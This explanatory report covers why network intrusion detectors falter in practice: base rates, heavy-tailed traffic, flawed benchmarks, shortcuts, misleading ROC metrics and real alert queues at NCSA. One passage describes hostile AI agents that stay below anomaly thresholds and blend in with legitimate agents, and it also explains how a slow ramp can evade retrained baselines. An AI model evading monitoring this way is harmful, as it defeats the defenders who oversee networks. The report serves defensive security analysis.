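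Another recent detector combines the two approaches by using known attacks to help it learn what harmless traffic looks like. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that the detector's AUROC on unseen attacks is about 0.06 higher than that of earlier models. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless event. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful detector when attacks are rare. In Zaro's tests, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on unseen port scans but caught only 10% of them at the 1% threshold, because most of the scans scored higher than most harmless flows but lower than the highest-scoring 1%.

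### The strangest harmless events

Harmless traffic can include extreme values. A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations above the mean. If the values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the rule flags about 0.13% of them. But many quantities on a network, such as transfer size, have a much heavier tail, with most values small and a few enormous.

The Pareto distribution is a simple model of this. If the smallest possible value is 1, the share of values above x is x^(−a), where a is the exponent. With an exponent of 2.5, which is chosen here for illustration, the calculation is:

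mean = a / (a − 1) = 2.5 / 1.5 = 1.67

standard deviation = √(a / ((a − 1)² (a − 2))) = √(2.5 / 1.125) = 1.49

threshold = 1.67 + 3 × 1.49 = 6.14

share above the threshold = 6.14^(−2.5) = 1.1%

The same rule flags about eight times as many values as it would under a normal distribution. With 100,000 harmless events a day, it raises about 1,070 false alarms instead of the 135 the operator expected.

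The gap widens at the low false alarm rates needed when attacks are rare. To flag only 1 harmless event in 100,000, a detector needs a threshold 4.3 standard deviations above the mean under the normal distribution. Under the Pareto distribution, the threshold is 100, or 66 standard deviations above the mean. An attacker could send 59 times the average volume without raising an alarm. If the Pareto exponent is 2 or less, the standard deviation is infinite, and a threshold calculated from past traffic tends to keep rising as the operator collects more data.

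An operator can avoid the wrong formula by setting the threshold from observed values, for instance at the level that 99% of harmless events stay below. Zaro did this and got the intended false positive rate of 1% on similar traffic. The heavy tail then leads to missed attacks instead, because an anomaly detector catches only attacks that look stranger than 99% of harmless flows. Zaro gives this as the reason why the isolation forest and the autoencoder caught so little.

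Large bursts remain normal in network traffic even when it is averaged over long periods. Sommer and Paxson illustrated this with Ethernet traffic that Leland and colleagues measured in August 1989. Graphs of packets per unit of time look similarly bursty whether the unit is a hundredth of a second or 100 seconds, a property called self-similarity. If the counts in successive intervals were independent, the variance of their average over m intervals would shrink in proportion to 1/m. In self-similar traffic it shrinks in proportion to 1/m^β, with β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.4, averaging over 100 intervals cuts the standard deviation by a factor of 2.5, compared with 10 for independent counts.

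The Stanford notes suggest comparing traffic with the usual level for the time of day or day of the week. This gives a more stable baseline but shows less detail, so a short attack may not be noticeable in the total.

### Traffic that nobody asked for

Normal traffic also includes a constant stream of hostile traffic. Researchers study it by recording the traffic that reaches network telescopes, which are blocks of unused internet addresses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so whatever arrives is unsolicited. Much of it is scanning, in which a machine tries many addresses to find one that responds.

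Pang and colleagues (2004) called this traffic the internet's "background radiation". On one arbitrarily chosen day, 138 outside machines each scanned at least 25,000 addresses at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Together they made about 8 million connection attempts, more than twice the number of successful incoming connections. Yegneswaran and colleagues used logs from more than 1,600 sites to estimate that there were about 25 billion intrusion attempts a day across the internet. These figures are about two decades old, so they are a poor guide to today's volume.

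Gates and Taylor use such studies to challenge another common assumption, that attacks are rare. Attacks outnumbered successful connections at the Berkeley laboratory, if scans count as attacks. Gates and Taylor suggest, perhaps not entirely seriously, that it may be time to detect legitimate traffic, filter it out and analyse the rest.

Frequent scanning doesn't refute the base-rate argument, because attempts can be common while successful intrusions remain very rare, as with password guessing. Scans do make the analyst's task harder, because they are both hostile and normal. A detector that treats them as normal will miss some hostile activity, while one that flags them may produce so many alerts that the analyst overlooks the others.

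### Learning from a network under attack

Training data from a live network will contain background scans. Taylor and Alves-Foss had to screen out a great deal of traffic before training their detector, NATE, on real data. Barbará and colleagues tried to automate the screening by keeping only connections that matched patterns common to three days. They assumed that normal activity would appear on all three days and attacks would not. Background scanning happens every day, so some of it could pass such a filter.

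An intruder already inside the network is a greater problem. The Stanford notes, which use figures from the early 2010s, put the median time between a breach and its discovery at 300 to 400 days or more. An undetected intruder may therefore be active throughout a training period of a few weeks, and the detector will then learn the intruder's behaviour as normal. Simulated traffic avoids this problem but has other faults.

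Even a clean profile goes out of date. In another of Zaro's tests, three of the detectors were trained on the earliest 70% of the flows in each category, including harmless ones, and tested on the latest 30%. The threshold should have flagged 1% of harmless flows but flagged 1.4% to 1.6%, which is 40% to 60% more false alarms, although all the traffic came from the same five days. The convolutional network also caught 96.2% of known attacks instead of 99.9%.

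Denning anticipated this and gave more weight to recent behaviour in her profiles. Gates and Taylor found that later researchers usually did not explain how to retrain their detectors. Frequent retraining keeps up with changes in the network, but it also lets a patient attacker change the profile. Suppose a detector compares each day's outgoing traffic with the previous day's and raises an alarm at an increase of 20%. An attacker who increases the total by 15% a day can double it in five days without an alarm. A baseline covering several months would make this harder, but false alarms would also continue for longer after every legitimate change.

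### Legitimate AI agents

AI agents are a new source of change in network traffic. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, choosing and carrying out its own steps. An ordinary bot follows a script whose behaviour a detector can learn, but an agent works towards a goal and may take a different route each time, so its past traffic is a weaker guide to what it will do next.

In Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*, Zohaib Ahmed, chief executive of Resemble AI, distinguishes three kinds of agent that visit websites. Declared agents identify themselves, for example with a signed header. Undeclared agents don't identify themselves but leave the usual traces of browser automation software. Disguised agents change their browser's characteristics to look like ordinary visitors. Ahmed argues that detectors that only distinguish humans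 from bots often miss undeclared agents and almost always miss disguised ones.

The share of traffic that comes from agents is hard to measure because undeclared agents can pass for people, so a count of declared agents is only a minimum. Ahmed advises companies to start by finding out how much of the traffic on their own sites and apps comes from agents. Without this figure, they cannot tell whether a change in traffic comes from new customers, customers' agents or something hostile.

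Inside a company, agents can be even harder to recognise, because employees connect them to their e-mail and calendars without telling the security team, and the agents use the employees' own credentials. Ahmed says that in most logs an agent looks like a very busy person. He suggests looking for activity too fast for a person, such as 400 e-mails read in two minutes at 3 a.m.

That helps to find agents, but it makes the same signal less useful for finding intruders. Suppose, with invented figures, that an event is one account's activity in a day, that 1 account-day in 100,000 involves an intruder, and that half of all intruders read a mailbox at machine speed. If 1 harmless account-day in 100,000 shows the same behaviour, a third of the alarms are real. If 2% of employees then start using agents that read their mail this way every day, the false positive rate rises to 2% and only about one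 alarm in 4,000 is real, even though the intruders behave as before.

A company can recover much of this loss by listing the accounts with approved agents and profiling them separately. Ahmed recommends starting with the records of which applications each employee has allowed to access an account. The old rule then works again for accounts without agents, but an intruder who takes over an account with an approved agent can still read mail at machine speed without standing out.

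Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, make a broader version of this argument. They expect hostile agents to vary their behaviour, stay below the thresholds of anomaly detectors and blend in with the legitimate agents on a network, but acknowledge that almost nothing is known about the signatures and behaviour of such agents.

They also write that agents may be able to do this "unlike human attackers". That goes too far, because Tan and colleagues had shown by 2002 that people could adapt an attack to a detector's blind spots. But staying below a threshold usually means working slowly, which limits how many targets a human intruder can attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to pursue thousands of targets at once, so an attacker could keep each intrusion slow and still reach many networks. How well this would work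 depends on whether an agent can learn what is normal on a network before it does something unusual there.

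## Why do detectors that score above 99% in papers do worse on live networks?

Researchers test most network detectors in much the same way. They take recorded traffic with the attacks labeled, convert it into flows, and divide the flows into a training set and a test set. They train a model, choose a threshold for raising an alarm, and count the model's mistakes on the test set. Each of these steps can make a detector look better than it would on a live network.

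### Simulated traffic

Testing a detector requires correctly labeled traffic. Real traffic rarely has correct labels because some attacks go unnoticed, so researchers often generate their own traffic. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory did this for the 1998 and 1999 DARPA tests. Its testers knew which traffic was hostile because they had launched the attacks themselves.

In 2000 the computer scientist John McHugh criticized both tests because the laboratory had not shown that its background traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that cause false alarms. If a simulation leaves out the harmless oddities of real networks, a detector has fewer chances to raise false alarms, and its measured false positive rate is too low.

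In 2003, Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan compared the simulated 1999 data with real traffic from a university server. Several fields in the packet headers took only a few values in the simulation but many in real traffic. One was the time to live, a counter that each router on a packet's path lowers by one. The values 126 and 253 occurred only in attack traffic, while most harmless packets had 127 or 254. A detector could therefore recognise attacks by an accident of the laboratory's test network. When Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into the simulation, five anomaly detectors caught fewer attacks, but the reasons they caught them were more plausible.

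KDD Cup 99, a dataset drawn from the 1998 DARPA traffic for a data-mining competition, became a standard benchmark. *ST-GAT* (2026) lists its known faults as redundant records, unrealistic proportions of attacks and a lack of encrypted traffic. A model can score well on repeated records by memorising them. According to *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), Tavallaee and colleagues found that the redundancy and labelling errors inflated reported detection rates.

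Newer simulations can have similar problems. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) re-examines a recording used to test Kitsune, an anomaly detector built from a set of neural networks. The recording covers 119 minutes on a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine smart devices. After 74 minutes, the Mirai malware starts to spread and all harmless activity seems to stop.

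They then built a much simpler detector, which counts packets over ten seconds and raises an alarm if the count is outside its usual range. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it caught 99.6% of the malicious packets, compared with 88.2% for Kitsune. Arp and colleagues argue that the simulated attack was too conspicuous to justify a complex detector. They don't claim that counting packets would catch Mirai in practice, where an infection would probably make up a tiny proportion of the traffic.

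### Errors in CIC-IDS2017

CIC-IDS2017, which Zaro used in a corrected version, was meant to be a more modern benchmark. It covers 40 hours of traffic, including 14 types of attack and encrypted harmless traffic. A program called CICFlowMeter converted the packets into flows and calculated about 80 measurements for each flow.

Users later reported many errors. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets and measurements, wrongly constructed flows, inconsistent timestamps, labelling mistakes and outdated attack tools. Wrongly constructed flows can also cause labelling mistakes. For example, if the program ends a flow too early, the leftover packets become a second flow, which may be labelled an attack even though it contains nothing characteristic of one.

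Other researchers repaired or rewrote CICFlowMeter and ran it on the original packets, but some differences from a live network remained. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) explains that standard flow monitors have an active timeout, which closes a record after a fixed time even if the connection is still open. CICFlowMeter lacks one, even in its patched version. With a 60-second timeout, a standard monitor would split a ten-minute download into about ten records, but CICFlowMeter could produce a single record. A detector trained on the dataset might then never have seen the kind of record that a long download produces on a live network.

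Researchers disagree about how much the errors affect the scores. Zaro cites work by Lanvin and colleagues, who found that the errors substantially changed reported performance. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) reports that models still scored very high, without improving drastically, after researchers rebuilt the flows with another program and a 60-second limit. This suggests that the high scores don't depend entirely on CICFlowMeter's mistakes, but it doesn't show that the dataset is realistic, because the test used the same packets and attacks.

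Results on CIC-IDS2017 are hard to compare because the dataset has several versions, so two detectors may have been tested on different data. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) reports that even before the corrections, researchers used the dataset differently, and some left out whole types of attack.

### Training on the answers

The test set should contain only traffic that the model has not seen. Researchers often shuffle all the flows and split them at random between the training and test sets. But a single flood of traffic can produce thousands of nearly identical flows, and a random split puts some of them in each set. Shuffling also lets the model train on traffic recorded later than the traffic it is tested on, which is impossible on a live network.

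The size of the effect varies by dataset. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.8% of the test records in Edge-IIoTset also occurred in the training set, compared with at most 2% in CIC-DDoS2019 and CICIoT23. For the latter two, splitting the data randomly instead of into consecutive blocks changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, because a single record was usually enough to tell the two classes apart.

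Randomly splitting data into training and test sets can be harmless and still not show how a detector will perform on another day's traffic. When Alemayehu and colleagues trained on one day of CIC-DDoS2019 and tested on another, their neural network's false positive rate rose to 45.3%, although they had set its threshold to allow 1%. They suspect that much of the increase came from one file whose records had been shuffled, so even this result is a poor guide to performance on a live network. A small decision tree tested on the same day's traffic had a false positive rate of 0.4%.

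Related flows also make a test look larger than it is. Alemayehu and colleagues estimate that the 469,029 test cases in CICIoT23 gave as much information about accuracy as roughly 25,000 independent cases would. Treating each flow as independent therefore greatly understates the uncertainty in the reported error rates.

### Shortcuts

A model can also score well by learning a shortcut, which is a feature that distinguishes attacks from harmless traffic only in the dataset, as time-to-live values did in the DARPA data. For instance, if all the attacks in a dataset come from one range of addresses, a model can learn to flag that range without learning anything about attacks.

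A model's reliance on a shortcut doesn't show in its scores, because the shortcut works equally well on the test set. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, argue that network operators are reluctant to use such models because nobody can see how they reach their decisions. Their tool, Trustee, builds a small decision tree that imitates a trained model, so that people can see which measurements the model relies on. They used it to look for hidden biases in published models they could reproduce.

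*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) shows that models can switch to a new shortcut when an old one is removed. The researchers generated traffic on a campus network at the University of California, Santa Barbara, trained four models on it and applied Trustee. All four relied on the time to live, because almost all the machines that produced the harmless traffic had the same value. After the researchers changed how they collected data and retrained the models, the models relied on the initial window size, a setting that a computer announces when it opens a connection. After another change to the data collection, the researchers found no more obvious shortcuts. Trustee's trees only approximate the models, so subtler shortcuts could remain.

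Alemayehu and colleagues found shortcuts by looking at the data. On Edge-IIoTset, a decision tree given only twelve identifier columns, such as port and sequence numbers, reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) of 99.9%. They removed these columns before training. On CICIoT23, their own tree relied on a feature that was supposed to measure the time between packets, but its values were far too large for a flood of traffic. They suspect that it recorded when each capture took place.

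### Why a ROC curve hides the base rate

Even if the traffic is realistic, the labels are correct and the model has learned no shortcuts, the way researchers report its results can mislead. Many papers include a ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate don't depend on how common attacks are, because each is calculated from only one class of event. Adding more harmless events of the same kind increases false alarms in proportion, so the false-alarm rate and the ROC curve stay the same. Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, falls because there are more false alarms for the same number of true ones. A precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate, therefore shifts down as attacks become rarer.

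Arp and colleagues illustrate this with an invented detector that catches 99% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%. With 100 harmless events for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones, even though its ROC curve looks excellent. If half the events in a test set were attacks, 99% of its alarms would be correct. The medical test described earlier has the same two error rates, and so the same point on the ROC curve, but only about 1% of its positive results were correct because the base rate was 1 in 10,000.

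A ROC curve contains the information an operator needs, but in a part that is hard to see. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, precision can reach 50% only if the false positive rate falls within about the first ten-thousandth of the horizontal axis. The area under the curve (AUROC) depends almost entirely on the rest of the axis, so XGBoost could score well on port scans in Zaro's tests and still miss most of them.

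Two models with nearly the same area under the ROC curve can perform quite differently at low false positive rates. Arp and colleagues compared VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code, with a much simpler model. The areas were 0.984 and 0.986, but at a false positive rate of 2.9%, the neural network found 82% of the flaws and the simpler model found 96%. Arp and colleagues recommend calculating the area only up to a false positive rate an operator could tolerate.

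A precision-recall curve is realistic only if attacks make up about the same share of the test set as of the live network's traffic, and in most test sets their share is far higher. Testers need many attacks to measure the detection rate accurately, but it is a mistake to expect the precision from such a test set on a live network.

### A detector with 99.56% accuracy

The paper by Alemayehu and colleagues, first posted in August 2026 and later revised, contains all the figures needed to work out what a high score means in operation. The detector looks for denial-of-service attacks. One version is a GRU, a small neural network that reads records in sequence, here 16 flows at a time. It makes one decision for each new flow, and Alemayehu and colleagues set its threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless cases in separate validation data.

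On CIC-DDoS2019, the GRU was 99.56% accurate. It raised 240 false alarms on 42,623 harmless cases, a false positive rate of 0.56%, and missed 42 of 21,547 attacks, or 0.19%. About a third of the test cases were attacks, and 98.9% of the GRU's alarms were for real attacks.

Now suppose that 1 flow in 10,000 belongs to an attack. The precision formula gives

0.0001 × 0.9981 / (0.0001 × 0.9981 + 0.9999 × 0.0056) = 0.0175

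so only about 1 alarm in 57 is real. The authors' test network handled 340 flows a second, which is 29.4 million decisions a day. At that rate the result would be:

| | Test set | One day at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 64,170 | 29.4 million |
| Attack cases | 21,547 | about 2,940 |
| Real alarms | 21,505 | about 2,930 |
| False alarms | 240 | about 164,500 |
| Accuracy | 99.56% | 99.44% |
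| Precision | 98.9% | 1.75% |

Accuracy hardly changes, although each alarm has become almost useless on its own. Arp and colleagues suggest using the Matthews correlation coefficient instead for test sets with too many attacks. But it also depends on the share of attacks, and here it would fall from 0.99 to 0.13. Calculating precision at a stated base rate is more direct.

Alemayehu and colleagues did this calculation themselves, though their results table covers a hybrid of the GRU and a small decision tree. The hybrid had a false positive rate of 0.61% and missed 0.08% of attack cases. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, they report a precision of 14.1%, which matches the formula above. The GRU would reach about 15% at that base rate. At 1 in 10,000, the hybrid's precision would fall to 1.6%. They also report that on two of their three datasets, every model's precision was below 20% once fewer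 than 1 flow in 1,000 belonged to an attack.

A stricter threshold helps far more than a different model. With the threshold set to flag about 0.1% of harmless cases, the hybrid missed 0.11% of attack cases, and its precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 rose to 79.5%. At 1 in 10,000, the formula gives a precision of 28%, with about 7,600 false alarms a day. The new false positive rate is very uncertain, however, because it is based on about 11 false alarms in the test set.

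Even the looser threshold's error rate is uncertain. When Alemayehu and colleagues allowed for differences between the recorded files, the 95% interval for the hybrid's false positive rate ran from 0.16% to 1.78%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, precision could be from about 0.6% to 6%.

Counting by flow is also misleading for denial-of-service attacks, which produce many flows in a short time. The 2,940 attack flows in the example could all belong to one brief flood. During the flood, a large share of the alarms could be real, but on a day without one, all 164,500 alarms would be false. An operator would group alarms by source or time, as Alemayehu and colleagues point out, and this would considerably reduce their number.

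### How common are these mistakes?

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers that applied machine learning to security, all from the field's four leading conferences over the previous ten years. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten kinds of mistake, and a third helped settle disagreements. The table gives the number of papers in which each mistake was fully present and the researchers had neither corrected it nor limited their claims.

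| Mistake | Papers of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | 18 | 60% |
| Training with information unavailable in practice | 17 | 57% |
| Testing only in the laboratory | 14 | 47% |
| Unsuitable performance measures | 10 | 33% |
| Shortcuts in the data | 6 | 20% |
| Missing or weak comparison with other methods | 6 | 20% |
| Ignoring attackers who target the model itself | 5 | 17% |
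| Inaccurate labels | 3 | 10% |
| Choosing settings with the help of the test set | 3 | 10% |
| Ignoring the base rate | 3 | 10% |

Every reviewed paper made at least three of the ten mistakes, counting partial cases. Only three ignored the base rate outright, but others used measures that hide its effect, which could mislead readers. Forty-nine of the papers' authors answered a survey, and 77% of them agreed that security papers often ignore the base rate.

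These shares are a rough guide to network detection, because only four of the 30 papers were about it. Arp and colleagues also chose the papers as representative examples, not at random. Their shorter version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), repeats the shares without a new count.

No comparable count seems to exist for the network detectors of 2025 and 2026. In the neighbouring field of language models for security, *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports data leakage in 57% of the papers it covers, meaning that test material may have reached the training data. In its experiments on finding flaws in code, adding a fifth of the test set to the training data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11.

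Some recent work corrects these problems. Zaro removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from the corrected CIC-IDS2017, and tested detectors on attack families missing from their training data. Alemayehu and colleagues checked their datasets for duplicates and shortcuts, kept whole recordings out of training, set thresholds on separate data and calculated precision at realistic base rates. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes tests that train models on one dataset and evaluate them on another as still limited.

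Other papers correct only part of the problem. Apurba and colleagues reject accuracy as a measure because 97.47% of the flows in their dataset are harmless. They instead average the F1 score over the types of traffic, so rare attacks count as much as common ones. Their best conventional model, XGBoost, scored only 0.475. But this average still doesn't show what share of alarms would be real on a live network. Attacks make up about 2.5% of their dataset, 250 times the base rate in the GRU example.

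Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *VPID*, still report conventional metrics for a small-company detector, with a precision of 94.5%, a detection rate of 88.3% and a false positive rate below 1.5%. These figures are consistent only if attacks made up at most about 23% of the test cases. If the false positive rate is close to 1.5%, about 1 alarm in 170 would be real on a network where 1 case in 10,000 is an attack.

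*Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) argues that papers could often fix their reporting by publishing the number of cases in each class and the source of the data alongside the two error rates. Readers could then calculate precision for their own networks, but only if the error rates hold there, which is much harder to establish. Alemayehu and colleagues ran an earlier version of their detector on a real industrial gateway, where its false positive rate was 0.71%, but the traffic came from simulated factory equipment and they never tried it in a working plant.

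## What do real alert queues contain, and how do analysts respond?

Few organisations let researchers study their alerts, because the data are sensitive. But the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois gave researchers four years of network alerts and twenty years of reports on successful attacks. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used these records in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* to work out what had set off the alerts and which belonged to real intrusions.

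### Four years of alerts at a supercomputing centre

NCSA has thousands of servers and more than 17,000 active users. Nine people staff its security operations centre, which investigates alerts. Parts of the network are open to researchers anywhere in the world, so a login from an unfamiliar country is often legitimate. The alerts come from rules that match predefined patterns in the logs of Zeek, the traffic monitor described earlier. Yang and colleagues had no access to alerts from the centre's other tools, so the full workload was larger.

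The data contain 115.6 million alerts from April 2018 to July 2022, with a gap in late 2020. The paper's range of 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day comes from two averages, 134,000 before the gap and 24,000 after it. The higher average includes heavy scanning by a variant of the Mirai malware in 2018. By the second period the centre had better rules and a "black hole router", which automatically blocks the addresses behind some kinds of alert.

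The percentages in the paper cover only the second period, which lasted 578 days. Dividing the counts by 578 gives the daily figures:

| Cause | Alerts | Share | Alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Attack attempts that failed | 3,948,645 | 27.37% | 6,832 |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.91% | 12,209 |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% | 5,922 |
| Total | 14,429,534 | 100% | 24,965 |

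A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule, but on activity with a legitimate reason.

The average of two true alerts a day is misleading, because 1,101 of the 1,114 came from one intrusion on one morning. The other two known intrusions produced the remaining 13, and nearly every day had no true alerts. There were about 4.8 million alerts for each known intrusion. Axelsson had assumed two attempted intrusions a day at an installation with a couple of dozen users. This much larger network had three known successful intrusions in 19 months, but thousands of failed attempts every day.

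The router dealt with 44.9% of the alerts, which left 13,764 a day. About 7,840 were benign triggers, and almost all the rest were unexplained. If all nine members of the team spent eight hours every day on alerts alone, they would have 19 seconds for each one. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. Most alerts at NCSA were probably much simpler, but the team clearly could not have investigated each one.

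### How reliable are the labels?

Yang and colleagues identified true attacks by taking the centre's incident reports and searching the same day's alerts for the addresses of the attacker and the compromised machines. They counted an alert as a failed attempt if the router had blocked the traffic and the alert was not a benign trigger. To find benign triggers, they went through every type of alert with two of the centre's analysts and wrote rules for recognising activity with a known legitimate reason. They kept these rules conservative, so the real share of benign triggers is probably above 49%.

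The remaining alerts are unknown and may include attempts that the router did not block, undocumented benign triggers and intrusions that nobody noticed. They also include any false alarms in the strict sense, where a rule misidentifies harmless activity as an attack. Yang and colleagues define such false alarms but could not count them. If their other labels are right, such false alarms make up at most 24% of the alerts.

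Some of the labels were wrong at first. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 of the 578 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the router and had not documented. The researchers also found 384 internal machines that had set off scanning alerts for no recorded reason. Some were web crawlers, and others were scanners that another part of the institution had set up without properly informing the security team.

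"Benign trigger" is also a broad category here. About 2.7 million of the 7 million alerts came from security firms hired to test the centre's defences. Another 2.6 million were mostly notices that Zeek had failed to log something, which is not really a security event. About 92% of the alerts from hired testers concerned a serious flaw in the Log4j software library that became public in late 2021. That flaw therefore accounts for about 17% of all alerts in the period, and the mix in another year could look quite different.

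### What the alerts missed

Eleven attacks succeeded during the four years. The team found seven of them through network alerts and learned of the other four from users or other outside parties and tools. In those four, the attacker had taken over an existing account or used one to mine cryptocurrency. Stealing a few credentials or sending a few phishing e-mails from a valid account creates little unusual traffic.

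Seven out of eleven is a detection rate of 64%, close to the 70% that Axelsson considered realistic. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 85%. The rate is also probably too high, because it counts only attacks that somebody eventually discovered. Since 2011 the centre has found almost every recorded attack on the day it began, but those records also leave out intruders nobody has discovered.

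In the intrusion that produced 1,101 alerts, detection depended on what the attacker did after getting in. At 3:42 a.m. on 10 November 2021, the attacker connected to a database that had an account with no password, and no alert went off. Two minutes later the compromised server scanned 250 outside machines within five seconds, which caused the first alert. It set off about 1,100 more before an analyst noticed at 7:11 and cut the server off. Without the activity that caused these alerts, the team might not have noticed the intrusion. The attacker's address had scanned the network on five days about a month earlier, and each scan had raised an alert, but there were thousands of similar alerts every day.

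### False alarms and benign triggers

Yang and colleagues took the term "benign trigger" from interviews with analysts. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, then interviewed 21 people at seven centres, of which five were in the UK, one in Bulgaria and one in India. Five of the seven monitor other organisations' networks for a fee. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, so the sample is not random.

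The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of the team's alarms that were false. The analyst added, "but we still have to look at them". In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently raised false positives, and two disagreed. Some also estimated how many of the alerts they investigated were legitimate. One said 1 in 100 and another said 50 in 200, which would be precisions of 1% and 25%.

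These answers seemed to contradict an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues, in which analysts had not considered false positives a significant problem. A possible explanation from the interviews is that analysts used "false positive" for two different things, and most of the alarms they complained about were benign triggers. One analyst gave the example of rules that detect outdated versions of Java. The rules correctly identify software that an attacker could exploit, but many companies have a lot of it, so the rules produce many alerts.

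The distinction matters to analysts because the two kinds of alert need different responses. If a rule misidentifies harmless activity, the rule needs rewriting. If it correctly identifies legitimate activity, the organisation has to change the activity, record an exception or accept the alerts. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that calling both "false positives" makes a tool look faulty when it may be working correctly.

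The line between a false alarm and a benign trigger isn't always clear. One of the monitored companies sells a piece of furniture whose name apparently includes the words "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The rule correctly matched the phrase, but nobody had issued a database command. Whether these alarms count as false alarms or benign triggers depends on whether the rule is meant to detect the phrase or the attack.

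### What the distinction changes in the base-rate argument

Benign triggers differ from the false alarms in earlier sections, which were mistakes a detector made on some fraction of harmless events and which a better detector would make less often. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule recognises every network scan perfectly. Hired testers scan the network 100 times a day, and an intruder scans it once a month. Only about 1 alarm in 3,000 then comes from an intruder, and the rule cannot get any better at recognising scans.

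Axelsson's formula still gives the right precision if the false positive rate includes benign triggers, but that rate then depends mostly on how much legitimate activity on a particular network resembles an attack. A rule that often fires on hired testers at one organisation could have a rate near zero at another that never hires them. A laboratory test can't measure the rate unless its traffic includes the hired testers, old software and forgotten scanners found on the network where the detector will run.

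The distinction also affects what "precision" means. The same 14.4 million alerts from NCSA give very different figures, depending on which alerts count as real:

| Alerts that count as real | Number | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.008% |
| Successful attacks and failed attempts | 3,949,759 | 27% |
| Every alert with a correct match, including benign triggers | 11,006,771 | 76% |

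An analyst looking for intruders would care about the first figure, though a vendor could defend the last. These figures are shares of alerts, not of all network events, so none of them is a base rate. Yang and colleagues recommend testing models with a share of true attacks as low as 0.01%. That is sensible for software that sorts alerts, but a detector that examines raw traffic would face a much lower share.

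Benign triggers are easier to deal with than random errors because they recur, whereas each random error would need a separate explanation. At NCSA, hired testers and logging failures together caused about 36% of all alerts. An analyst who recognises the source can dismiss thousands of alerts at once, so counting alerts exaggerates the work.

Anomaly detectors probably gain less from this, though none of these studies measured an anomaly detector's queue. The alerts at NCSA came from written rules, some of which count events such as a machine's DNS queries in a day, and only two of the 20 people in Alahmadi's survey used tools based on machine learning. By the analysts' definition, most of an anomaly detector's unwanted alerts would be benign triggers, since the activity really was unusual. But unusual harmless events often have a new cause each time, which leaves no recurring source to dismiss.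 One lead analyst expected such tools to raise many false alarms because people don't "do the same stuff every day".

### What people do when most alarms are false

Axelsson assumed that most operators would lose faith in a system once half its alarms were false. At NCSA the share was far higher, but analysts still used the queue. In one case, somebody used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, and the only related alert was one of 24,921 that day. According to the centre's records, that alert led to the discovery. It may have stood out because the team had written a new rule after an earlier mining incident raised no network alert. In the interviews, analysts looked first at tools they considered reliable and respected alarms they had designed themselves, so people don't seem to trust or distrust a queue as a whole.

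They had much less respect for alarms that came without an explanation. One interviewee said that a tool cannot earn respect if it doesn't explain its alarms, and another said that a vague description can lead to no action at all. Some analysts who monitor other companies' networks instead pass on too many alarms to their customers, including false ones, because they fear looking incompetent if they miss something.

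Most of the evidence on alarm fatigue is self-reported in this way. The Yang and colleagues presentation cites an industry survey in which 51% of 2,303 security staff felt their team was overwhelmed. This shows that the problem is widespread, but not how many real alerts people miss because of it. The controlled experiment described earlier was too small to settle that.

The number of people on duty also affects when attacks are discovered. At NCSA, attacks over the twenty years started more often outside working hours, but the team discovered most of them during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. Discoveries were most common on Mondays and least common on Sundays.

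### An alert that waited 58 hours

Capita, a British company that administers pensions among other services, responded too late to a real alert in 2023. On 22 March, an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file, and a high-priority alert went off within ten minutes, according to *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Some automatic measures followed, but Capita did not quarantine the computer for 58 hours, during which the attackers exploited Capita's systems. Capita realised on 31 March that it was the victim of a ransomware attack. By then the attackers had copied data on 6,656,037 people, according to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025).

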